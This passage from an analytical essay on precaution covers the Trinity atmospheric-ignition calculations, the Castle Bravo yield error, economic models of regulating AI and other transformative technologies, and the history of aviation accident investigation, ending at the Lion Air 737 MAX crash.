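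The conclusion therefore had three supports, and an error in one would not necessarily have invalidated the others. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, though the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs by then.

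### How much risk the physicists accepted

LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of disaster. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), finds its arguments convincing but sees no way to derive an estimate from the report. Compton is nevertheless said to have considered a chance of about three in a million the most he would accept. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure, but he thinks it may show how much Compton was willing to risk to build the bomb.

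The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day. Anyone who counted only expected deaths among the living could therefore accept Compton's limit if the bomb was likely to shorten the war by even a day. Jonas would have rejected the risk because it endangered the existence of humanity, and Bostrom would have included in the count all the people who would never be born.

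Hardly anyone outside the project had a chance to object. On the eve of the first test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves. James Conant, a senior science administrator who watched the explosion, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash was much longer and brighter than he had expected.

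The next spring, before the first underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe with a similar worry about the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a disaster looked very weak.

Later work supported the people who had gone ahead. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that a nuclear detonation could not spread through the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. The oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and were ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons.

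### What the physicists missed at Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos had predicted about 5 megatons, and the bomb produced about 15.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the risks of particle physics, describes the cause. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, 40 percent lithium-6 and 60 percent lithium-7. The scientists expected the lithium-6 to feed the fusion reaction, but their model left out the lithium-7's contribution. Fast neutrons inside the bomb split the lithium-7 as well, producing tritium, an excellent fusion fuel.

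Fallout reached inhabited islands in the Marshalls and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. Many of the islanders developed thyroid disease years later. But people survived, and the scientists could correct the model.

An error of a factor of three is larger than the thinnest margin in LA-602. Part of the reason to trust that calculation anyway is that it had a different aim from the Bravo estimate. The Bravo team wanted the most likely yield, and a best estimate can miss in either direction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they chose assumptions that favoured ignition and checked whether the reaction would still die out. The people at Trinity were not especially good at best estimates either. The chemist George Kistiakowsky expected a yield of about 1 kiloton and watched from an earth mound five miles away. *Agencies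 and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the yield was 18.6 kilotons. That error did not affect the risk to the atmosphere, because even a bomb thousands of times larger would have been far too small to ignite it.

However, pessimistic assumptions help only with processes that somebody has thought of, and the trouble at Bravo came from one that nobody had included. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used Bravo to make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They argued that the probability of a disaster includes both the risk if the safety argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand is fatally flawed, and disaster follows in one in a thousand of the flawed cases. The true risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate,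 and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

Careful experts do make such mistakes. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, began work in 2000, physicists wrote two papers arguing that it could not destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* reports that Kent later found conceptual errors in the mathematics of both.

Calculation can therefore replace the first trial only when the physics is well understood, the margin is large, and the conclusion is supported by several arguments that do not share the same weak point. The ignition problem came close to meeting these conditions. In October 1945, however, Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because before Trinity they had extrapolated further from known facts. Teller had a motive to say this, since he was arguing for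 the hydrogen bomb, but he was right that a calculation has the least experience behind it at the first trial.

### The objection that precaution forbids every option

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) gave the best-known argument against strong precaution, the rule that regulators must act against any possible risk, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that such a rule "leads in no direction at all", because inaction and regulation both carry risks. He gave the Wingspread statement as one example of strong precaution, and did not object to weak versions such as the Rio declaration.

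Regulation can cause harm in several ways. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also makes them wait for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

Sunstein illustrated this with a proposal to cut the legal limit for arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might have been killing more than a hundred people a year. But the new one would cost over 200 million dollars a year and might save as few as six lives. By one disputed estimate, every 7 million dollars of regulatory cost leads to one death through lost income, in which case the new limit could kill nearly thirty people a year. Since either limit might cause deaths, a regulator required to avoid every possible risk to life could not choose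 either.

Sunstein thought people overlook this because they look at one hazard at a time. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains, and many assume nature is safer than technology.

The atomic bomb fits his argument well. In 1942 the Americans believed they were racing Germany, and Hitler having the only atomic bomb was also a possible catastrophe. By the time of the Trinity test, Germany had surrendered, and the remaining reasons for haste were the war with Japan and diplomacy. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* notes that if the test had been delayed, President Truman would have begun the Potsdam conference without knowing whether he had a working bomb. Delay had real drawbacks by then, but none that could be called ruin for humanity.

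A related objection is that people can describe almost anything as possibly catastrophic. Wildavsky and Weiner had already complained that there is no limit to the catastrophes people can imagine. The philosopher Neil Manson went further in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He argued that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy, it is also enough to forbid that remedy, since a critic can always invent a chain of events by which the remedy ends in catastrophe. For example, a treaty to limit carbon emissions might cause poverty, which might cause a nuclear war.

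### Limiting the rule

Defenders of precaution have answered these objections by narrowing the rule, most simply by requiring that the feared harm be at least minimally plausible. Sunstein conceded that even his strong version needs some scientific basis, and Manson's treaty would fail most such tests. Teller's idea passed because he could name the reaction, the fuel and the source of heat, and other physicists could check each.

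Another change is to make the response proportionate to the evidence. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that a version of the principle should not recommend precautions that it would also forbid, and that people should prefer the less costly of the acceptable precautions. A society can respond to a feared catastrophe with less than a ban, though critics often write as if a ban were the only option. The physicists of 1942 feared a danger to the whole planet and began with a small step, asking a colleague to do some calculations. A society that needs little evidence to start an investigation, and much more to impose a ban, can look into many such fears without being paralysed by them. This works less well where no calculation can settle the matter, because the investigation may then go on indefinitely and amount to a ban.

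The most important change, which Taleb and colleagues support, is to apply the strict rule only to possible ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, and to weigh costs and benefits as usual in all other cases. The strict rule would then not apply to the arsenic example, since a society can recover from either an expensive water standard or a lax one. The change does not help when either choice could lead to ruin. Somebody then has to judge which catastrophe is more likely, and treating both as infinitely bad makes that judgment impossible.

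People also disagree about which technologies meet the condition. Taleb and colleagues exempt small amounts of nuclear power from the strict rule because the damage from an accident is mostly local and well studied. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops because modified plants can cross with wild ones and spread irreversibly. The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, objects that their scenario ignores biological constraints. In their *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues told another critic that they had not performed a statistical analysis anchored in biological experiments. That is a weak defence on this point, because their rule depends on whether a harm can spread through the whole system, which for a crop can only be settled with biological evidence.

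Sunstein later proposed two limited principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, regulators who do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares at a fixed price. A government that suspects a dam would wipe out a species of fish might pay for two years' delay while biologists study the river. If the fish turn out to be safe, the government has lost two years of electricity but can still build the dam. Sunstein added that precautions can be irreversible too, because nobody can recover money spent on a safer but useless factory. The principle therefore gives a reason to pay a limited amount for delay.

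Sunstein's second principle calls for special precautions against catastrophe. He argued that people often underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count, and that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. The case for precaution is stronger when nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators may then have reason to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. He would not use maximin everywhere, since it can require people to give up a great deal to avoid something extremely improbable.

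The most obvious way to apply the first principle before Trinity was to delay the test and measure how readily nitrogen nuclei react, since the calculation relied on a guess about that. Each month of delay might have meant another month of war with Japan. The measurement would have given the physicists a firmer answer, but they already had several independent arguments for the same conclusion, so a long delay was probably not worthwhile. Delay would have been much more worthwhile if the safety of the test had depended on a single model, as the predicted yield of Castle Bravo did.

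## What economic models say about learning by use and learning by waiting

Delaying the Trinity test would have been worthwhile only if the physicists had learned something during the delay. Economists have modeled this kind of choice, in which a society can use a new technology everywhere, use it a little, or put it off. The models give very different advice, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about where knowledge comes from. *Learning by waiting* means finding out about a technology's harms through research and the passage of time, without wider use. *Learning by doing* means finding out about them by using the technology, so more use gives more information.

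### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that planners who treat the average expected outcome as certain will make irreversible decisions too often.

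What those planners overlook is the value of being able to decide later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote it as one formula:

option value = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

Here B(0, θ) is the later benefit of leaving the forest alone, B(1, θ) is the later benefit of having the road, θ is whatever people will have learned by then, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The first term is the average result for someone who learns θ and then picks the better option. The second is the best average result for someone who has to pick before learning θ. The difference is never negative, because a person who waits can always make the choice they would have made without learning θ.

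Suppose that in later years the road will bring either a gain of 10 million francs or a loss of 8 million, with equal chances, and leaving the forest counts as zero. The average is a gain of 1 million, so a planner who had to decide today would build. If the planner can wait to learn which outcome will occur, they will build only in the good case, for an average gain of 5 million. The option value is therefore 4 million francs, and building at once makes sense only if having the road in the meantime is worth more than that.

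The planner in this example cares only about averages, not about risk. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had used the average anyway. Sunstein's proposal that regulators pay for delay rests on the same reasoning.

As the OECD explains, delay has extra value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

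Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive while the land was left undeveloped. This assumption is reasonable for a forest, because biologists can study it and planners can watch traffic grow elsewhere. It is more doubtful for a new technology, whose harms may not appear until people use it.

### A model in which time alone brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024; first circulated in 2023) applied this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI that could spread through the whole economy. In its model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology will lead to a disaster with probability μ. If so, the disaster arrives at a random moment, at an average rate of λ per year. It damages every sector using the new technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

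As long as no disaster occurs, people grow more confident that none will. Their belief changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The belief falls faster when λ is large, because a disaster that would have come quickly is easier to rule out when it hasn't happened. The belief changes slowly when people are already nearly certain either way.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with an initial disaster probability of 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assumed that a disaster, if one was coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive, that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and that the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the probability of disaster falls to about 13 percent after ten years without one, 8 percent after twenty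 and 3 percent after forty.

A sector should switch to the new technology once its yearly gain in output exceeds its expected yearly loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of being unable to return to the old technology, times the present value of everything the sector would then lose. The least dangerous sectors switch first. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, but almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 percent.

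Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the counterintuitive result that people should adopt a better technology more slowly. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, as when better text generators produce better disinformation, so a sector that cannot switch back suffers more. Second, when a technology improves quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years gives up relatively little, while a disaster could ruin the benefits in all the years that follow.

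Under Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule, the first sectors should take up the faster technology in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one, and its lead lasts until about year 22. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the discount rate. They discount the future at 4 percent a year, which growth of 3.8 percent nearly offsets, so output a century away counts almost as much as output today. The result also requires the damage to be at least as large as the output the new technology produces. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption, although it should still be gradual.

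Private firms would adopt a new technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. A simpler rule, which delays adoption in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, would do better than no regulation.

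The model's weak point is its assumption that society learns about the risk of disaster even when nobody uses the technology. In the slower case, nobody uses it for the first 18 years, yet the estimated probability of disaster falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent. If the disaster arrived during those years, society would learn that the technology was dangerous and lose nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and defended it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They left to future work the case in which early use speeds up learning.

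### A model in which harm shows only in use

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed that people can discover that a technology is harmful only by using it, and that the chance of discovery rises with the amount of use. He asked how the prospect of learning should change early adoption, compared with a case where nobody would learn anything. In his table, an optimist would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist would not.

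| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, no change for pessimists |

The bottom row describes Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Research continues whether or not anyone uses the technology, so the chance to learn is no reason to adopt it early. If adoption is also irreversible, an optimist has a reason to wait for the results. In the top row, society learns only by using the technology, so a pessimistic society that never tries it will never find out whether its pessimism was justified.

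A small example shows how much reversibility matters. It has two periods, with the second weighted at 0.9 of the first. Full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, and if the technology is harmful, it also does damage of 5, for a net loss of 4. Using the technology at a fraction *x* of full scale brings that fraction of the benefit and damage. If the technology is harmful, *x* is also the chance that people discover the harm before the second period.

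Without learning, full use is worth 1 − 5μ in each period, where μ is the probability of harm, so society should adopt the technology if μ is below 0.20.

If people can instead learn by doing, a full trial shows for certain whether the technology is harmful, and society can withdraw it if so. A safe technology yields a gain of 1 now and 0.9 later, while a harmful one causes a single loss of 4 before it is withdrawn. The trial is worthwhile if 1.9(1 − μ) is greater than 4μ, which is true when μ, the probability of harm, is below about 0.32. At 0.30, society should expect to lose 0.5 in the first period, but the information from the trial is worth 0.63, so the trial should go ahead.

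If adoption is irreversible, society can expand in the second period but cannot cut back. Discovering the harm then only prevents further expansion. The expected value of starting at scale *x*, and going to full scale if no harm appears, is

V(*x*) = (*x* + 0.9)(1 − 5μ) + 3.6μ*x*(1 − *x*)

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero at *x* = 0, where nobody learns anything, and zero at *x* = 1, where people learn everything but can no longer use it. Setting the slope to zero gives the best starting scale:

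*x* = ½ + (1 − 5μ) / 7.2μ

Full use is best only when the probability of harm is below about 0.12. At 0.20, it is best to start at half scale, which has an expected value of 0.18, while full use and no use both have an expected value of zero. The best scale falls to about 41 percent at a probability of 0.23. Above that, it drops straight to zero, because no trial would yield enough information to outweigh its expected harm.

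| Probability of harm | Best first-period use without learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Full | Full | Full |
| 0.15 | Full | Full | 73% |
| 0.20 | Full or none | Full | 50% |
| 0.22 | None | Full | 44% |
| 0.30 | None | Full | None |
| 0.35 | None | None | None |

Two of the limits printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript are too high and do not follow from the payoffs he sets out. With these numbers, the printed limits would be 0.46 instead of 0.32 for reversible adoption, and 0.27 instead of 0.23 for irreversible adoption. The errors do not change the pattern in his four-way table.

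The length of the future makes a larger difference, because the longer people expect to live with a technology, the more they gain from being able to withdraw it. Suppose that society's decision after the first period is permanent. A full trial of a reversible technology would then be worthwhile at any probability of harm up to 0.71, because a safe technology would keep producing benefits indefinitely. Full use of an irreversible technology at the start would be right only if the probability of harm were below about 0.02.

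### How good the laboratory has to be

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work for general readers, claims more than his model supports. According to the summary, there is no longer any reason to delay when only real-world use can reveal harms. That is true in the reversible case, but in the irreversible case the optimist in Gans's model should start more slowly.

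Society can also learn about most technologies through some testing before release. In the example, a full trial of a reversible technology is worth 0.13 when the probability of harm is 0.30. Waiting one period for a laboratory test with a 55 percent chance of detecting the harm would be worth slightly more. Because the test does no damage while it runs, it can miss nearly half of the harmful technologies and still be better than learning from public use.

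Gans thinks laboratory learning works when conditions there resemble those outside, as with medicines and building materials. He is more doubtful when harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Testing can also hold back something useful. A test of generative AI in schools might show that it demotivates students but miss benefits of personal tutoring that take longer to appear.

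Gans (2024) gave more cautious practical advice than the summary in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary for a business magazine. He recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people could find harms while they could still limit the damage. Small experiments are most useful if the first users reveal a disproportionate amount about the harm. If a quarter of full use gave an even chance of finding the harm, the best starting point for an irreversible technology at a probability of 0.20 would be one third of full scale instead of half, and the trial would be worth about 50 percent more.

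In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must undergo a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator either releases the system or withdraws it. The procedure resembles the staged trials that regulators require for medicines. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer it to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each developer believes.

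### A cap on the speed of expansion

Many harms appear only after both use and time. If a pesticide causes illness after ten years, a large trial lasting one season will miss it, and a ten-year trial on a few farms may involve too few people to show it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, expanding the technology and waiting both provide information, but expansion cannot be undone and waiting postpones the benefits.

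Koh and Sanguanmoo also modeled the regulator and the firm separately. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to expand, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm might learn or exactly how much keener it is. They therefore looked for the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have.

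The solution is to limit how fast use of the technology can grow. In each period the regulator caps the technology's scale, then sets the next cap based on what it has learned. For the pesticide, a ministry might allow 10,000 hectares in the first year and 50,000 in the second if bird counts and hospital records stay normal. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can expand as slowly as it likes.

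If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the pace of expansion directly, so it sets the caps at the pace it would have chosen. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the caps. The firm is keener to expand than society is, so any news bad enough to slow the firm would also make society want it to slow down. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve the result.

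Other policies can match this guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never later want to replace, provided the technology can take only a finite number of levels. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may speed up or hold back to influence the new ones.

Koh and Sanguanmoo had explained the need for a firm limit in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which modeled learning as coming only from development. The paper considered rare, extreme harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a financial crash. As long as no disaster happens, a developer grows slightly more optimistic, and this can be just enough to keep it going when a regulator with the same belief would stop. The resulting losses have no upper limit under a tax that rises steadily with development, whereas a fixed quota stops the developer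 however optimistic it has become.

That warning applies to a later remark of their own in the 2026 paper. They write that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems seems premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. If the harms to worry about are rare and extreme, a few years without significant harm are weak evidence against them.

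### Assumptions about governments and small harms

In all these models, the regulator can carry out whatever it decides. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that it would need some idea of the damage each sector might cause. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to monitor or enforce it. Gans models a single planner but points out that real governments can learn from trials in other countries, which gives each a reason to let others go first.

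The regulator in these models also acts as soon as people discover the harm. In the United States, however, sixteen years passed between the experiments that explained steamboat boiler explosions and an effective law. The case for learning by doing is weaker when the government may fail to act on what it learns. In the worked example, the highest probability of harm at which a full trial is worthwhile falls from 0.32 to 0.25 if the government has only an even chance of withdrawing a reversible technology after seeing the harm. If the government never acts, it falls to 0.20, the same as if nobody had learned anything.

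The models also depend on what a small harm can reveal about a large one. Gans's model has a single kind of harm, and observing it once proves that the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has no small harms to learn from, because the first bad news is the disaster itself. Real technologies often have several dangers with different causes. Fixing a chemical plant's minor leaks may teach its operators nothing about what would make the main tank explode. Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid this problem by allowing almost any pattern of evidence, but an official setting an actual cap would still need to judge how much a year without harm proved.

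The models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage is proportional to use, so a technology used in a tenth of the economy does roughly a tenth of the harm. This assumption suits disinformation or lost jobs, but it would not have suited the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. In that case, a single use would have done all the damage, and a smaller trial would have been no safer.

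People in the models learn whether a technology is dangerous, but none of the models includes Wildavsky's main claim, that coping with small harms makes a society better at coping with others. Koh and Sanguanmoo come closest. In an extension of their model, laws and safety research can make a dangerous technology safe, but this improvement comes from waiting rather than from harm. Gans treats preparation, such as cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs, as a separate investment. He finds that it partly replaces learning by doing, because a society gains less from discovering a harm early if the harm can do less damage.

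## Aviation: accidents turned into a system of learning

The first death in an aircraft accident was in 1908, according to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act eighteen years later, in 1926. It had taken twice as long to regulate steamboat boilers effectively. The act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, run navigation aids and investigate accidents. Aircraft makers and airlines had lobbied for it because they thought few people would buy tickets until the government vouched for the aircraft.

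Under this Act, the officials who ran the radio beacons and wrote the safety rules also investigated the crashes. In May 1935 a TWA airliner ran low on fuel in fog and crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce mainly blamed the airline, but a Senate committee then blamed the bureau and its navigation aids. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 put aviation under a new Civil Aeronautics Authority with its own Air Safety Board, which could investigate without answering to the people whose work it might criticise. Two years later President Roosevelt abolished the board and gave its duties to a body that also wrote safety rules.

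The next large reform followed a midair collision near the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956. A TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 had left Los Angeles three minutes apart on routes that crossed there, and all 128 people aboard died, according to *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Controllers were not responsible for separating aircraft in that airspace, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. Congress acted only in August 1958, after military jets had collided with two more airliners that spring. The Federal Aviation Act created a single civilian agency, the Federal Aviation Agency (now the FAA), to take charge of airspace that the military had partly run for itself.

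The overhaul begun after the Grand Canyon collision reduced the chance of midair collisions but did not eliminate it, according to the FAA's *Douglas DC-8 and Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation*. In December 1960, two airliners collided over New York, killing 128 people aboard and six on the ground.

### How investigators explained the Comet crashes

Britain had meanwhile shown how much investigators could learn from wreckage. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped its Comet flights. Engineers suspected a fire and made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

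The navy raised much of the first aircraft from the seabed, and government scientists at Farnborough pieced it together. They also put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. They used water, as the steamboat inspectors had, so that a failing cabin would tear instead of exploding. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including its real ones, the cabin split from the corner of a window. Repeated pressure had fatigued the metal. The wreckage from Elba showed the same kind of failure.

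De Havilland had done its own fatigue tests and approved the design. But before those tests, its engineers had overloaded the test section to check its strength, which stretched the metal around the corners and made the section last longer than an ordinary cabin would. A public court of inquiry heard all this in the autumn of 1954, so Boeing and Douglas could use the findings in their first jet airliners.

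### Who investigates, who makes the rules and who reports

Aviation authorities almost everywhere now investigate accidents in much the same way. International rules require that an investigation aim only at preventing accidents, leaving blame and liability to the courts. The United States gives this job to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress created in 1967 and made fully independent of the transport department in 1975. People suing for damages may not use the board's conclusions as evidence, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to hide their mistakes from investigators.

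The NTSB can only recommend changes. The FAA has to reply, but it decides whether to adopt them, partly because it also has to consider their cost. The FAA's orders are binding. An airworthiness directive can require every owner of an aircraft model to replace a part or stop flying, so a fault found in one aircraft can lead to repairs in thousands.

The FAA must also approve an aircraft design before anyone may sell tickets to fly in it, which is a fairly strict form of precaution. The manufacturer must show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, and that any combination of failures that could is extremely improbable, usually taken to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can check a rate that low by flying, so the estimate rests on calculation and ground tests, as the safety case for the Trinity test did, although aircraft engineers can use a century of accidents to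 decide what to calculate.

Pilots and air traffic controllers are the remaining source of knowledge, and the United States learned to use what they know properly only after a crash that another airline's crew could have warned about.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On the morning of 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, left Columbus, Ohio, for Washington National Airport. Strong crosswinds there made the crew divert to Dulles, west of the city, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. The plane was still more than forty miles out, in cloud and turbulence, when a controller cleared it for the approach.

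The crew took this to mean that they could descend to 1,800 feet, the first altitude on the chart's final approach section. The captain noticed that the chart also gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area they were crossing. After discussing it, the crew decided that a controller would not have cleared them if the descent were unsafe. The controller believed that avoiding high ground was the pilots' job. At 11:10 the aircraft hit Mount Weather, a ridge in Virginia 25 nautical miles northwest of Dulles. All 85 passengers and seven crew died, according to the NTSB report quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*.

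Investigators then discovered that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance several weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) recounts that the United pilots realised after landing how close they had come and reported it to their company. United warned its own crews but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

This was a *near miss*, an event that could have become an accident but did not. It was also a *precursor*, a less serious event with the same cause as a later accident. The United crew had learned the lesson without anyone being hurt, but 92 people later died because it was not shared outside the company.

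According to the Flight Safety Foundation, about five months after the crash the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report faults in the system, hoping to find problems before they caused accidents. But the FAA could suspend a pilot's licence, and few people want to confess to an agency that may punish them. NASA, which could not punish anyone, therefore took over the reports and opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. In return for a prompt report, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

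The idea already existed in Britain, where authorities had required reports of defects since 1964 and had encouraged voluntary reports of other incidents, according to Aerossurance. In the United States, winning the aviation community's support and trust had taken many years of effort, according to NASA. The deaths on Flight 514 created the political will, as those on the *Moselle* had for the first steamboat Act.

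### From accidents to precursors

Confidential reports became more important as crashes became rarer. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year, each with a one in ten million chance of a fatal crash. It will have one fatal crash to learn from every ten years, on average. But if one landing approach in a hundred is too fast or badly lined up, it will have 10,000 risky approaches to study every year.

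In 1997 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The team first worked out which kinds of past accidents had killed the most people and which changes would have prevented them. It aimed to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80 percent in ten years, and the FAA later put the reduction at 83 percent. Over time the team moved on to studying events that had harmed nobody. Higgins, who would like AI companies to set up a similar body, describes how analysts now study flight-recorder data from ordinary flights to spot approaches that are becoming riskier before anyone crashes.

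Airlines had to share data that a rival or a lawyer could use against them. They agreed early not to compete on safety, and a contractor removes the identifying details before pooling the records. The data-sharing programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

The method is limited because analysts have to know what to look for. They treat a fast approach as a precursor because fast approaches have ended in crashes. A new kind of failure has no such history, and its first warnings may look like routine faults.

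### How much safer flying has become

In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Air Transport Management*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated passengers' risk of death per boarding on commercial flights worldwide. The table combines figures from their work reported by Fortune (2025) and ScienceAlert.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
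| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

MIT News reports that the risk fell by a factor of 39 between the first period and the last, which works out to halving about every nine years. With four billion boardings a year, roughly the traffic before the pandemic, more than 11,000 passengers would die annually at the rate of the early 1970s, compared with about 290 at the latest rate.

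We cannot tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from investigating accidents. Jet engines are more reliable than piston engines, and airlines also wanted them for their speed and economy. But the risk kept falling for decades after jets had become standard, when the most obvious causes of crashes were already gone.

Deaths still vary widely from year to year. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths on board in about 40 million flights in 2024. In 2025, two disasters, the collision near Washington in January and the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June, killed 308 people on board.

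### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. The certification rules allowed this because Boeing had judged that a malfunction would be less than catastrophic, since pilots would recognise it within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manuals. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

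On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, struggled to hold the nose up until they cut power to the motor. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry left out the most serious problems and how the crew had recovered. The next morning a different Lion Air crew, who had not been warned, took off in the same aircraft with the same fault and crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

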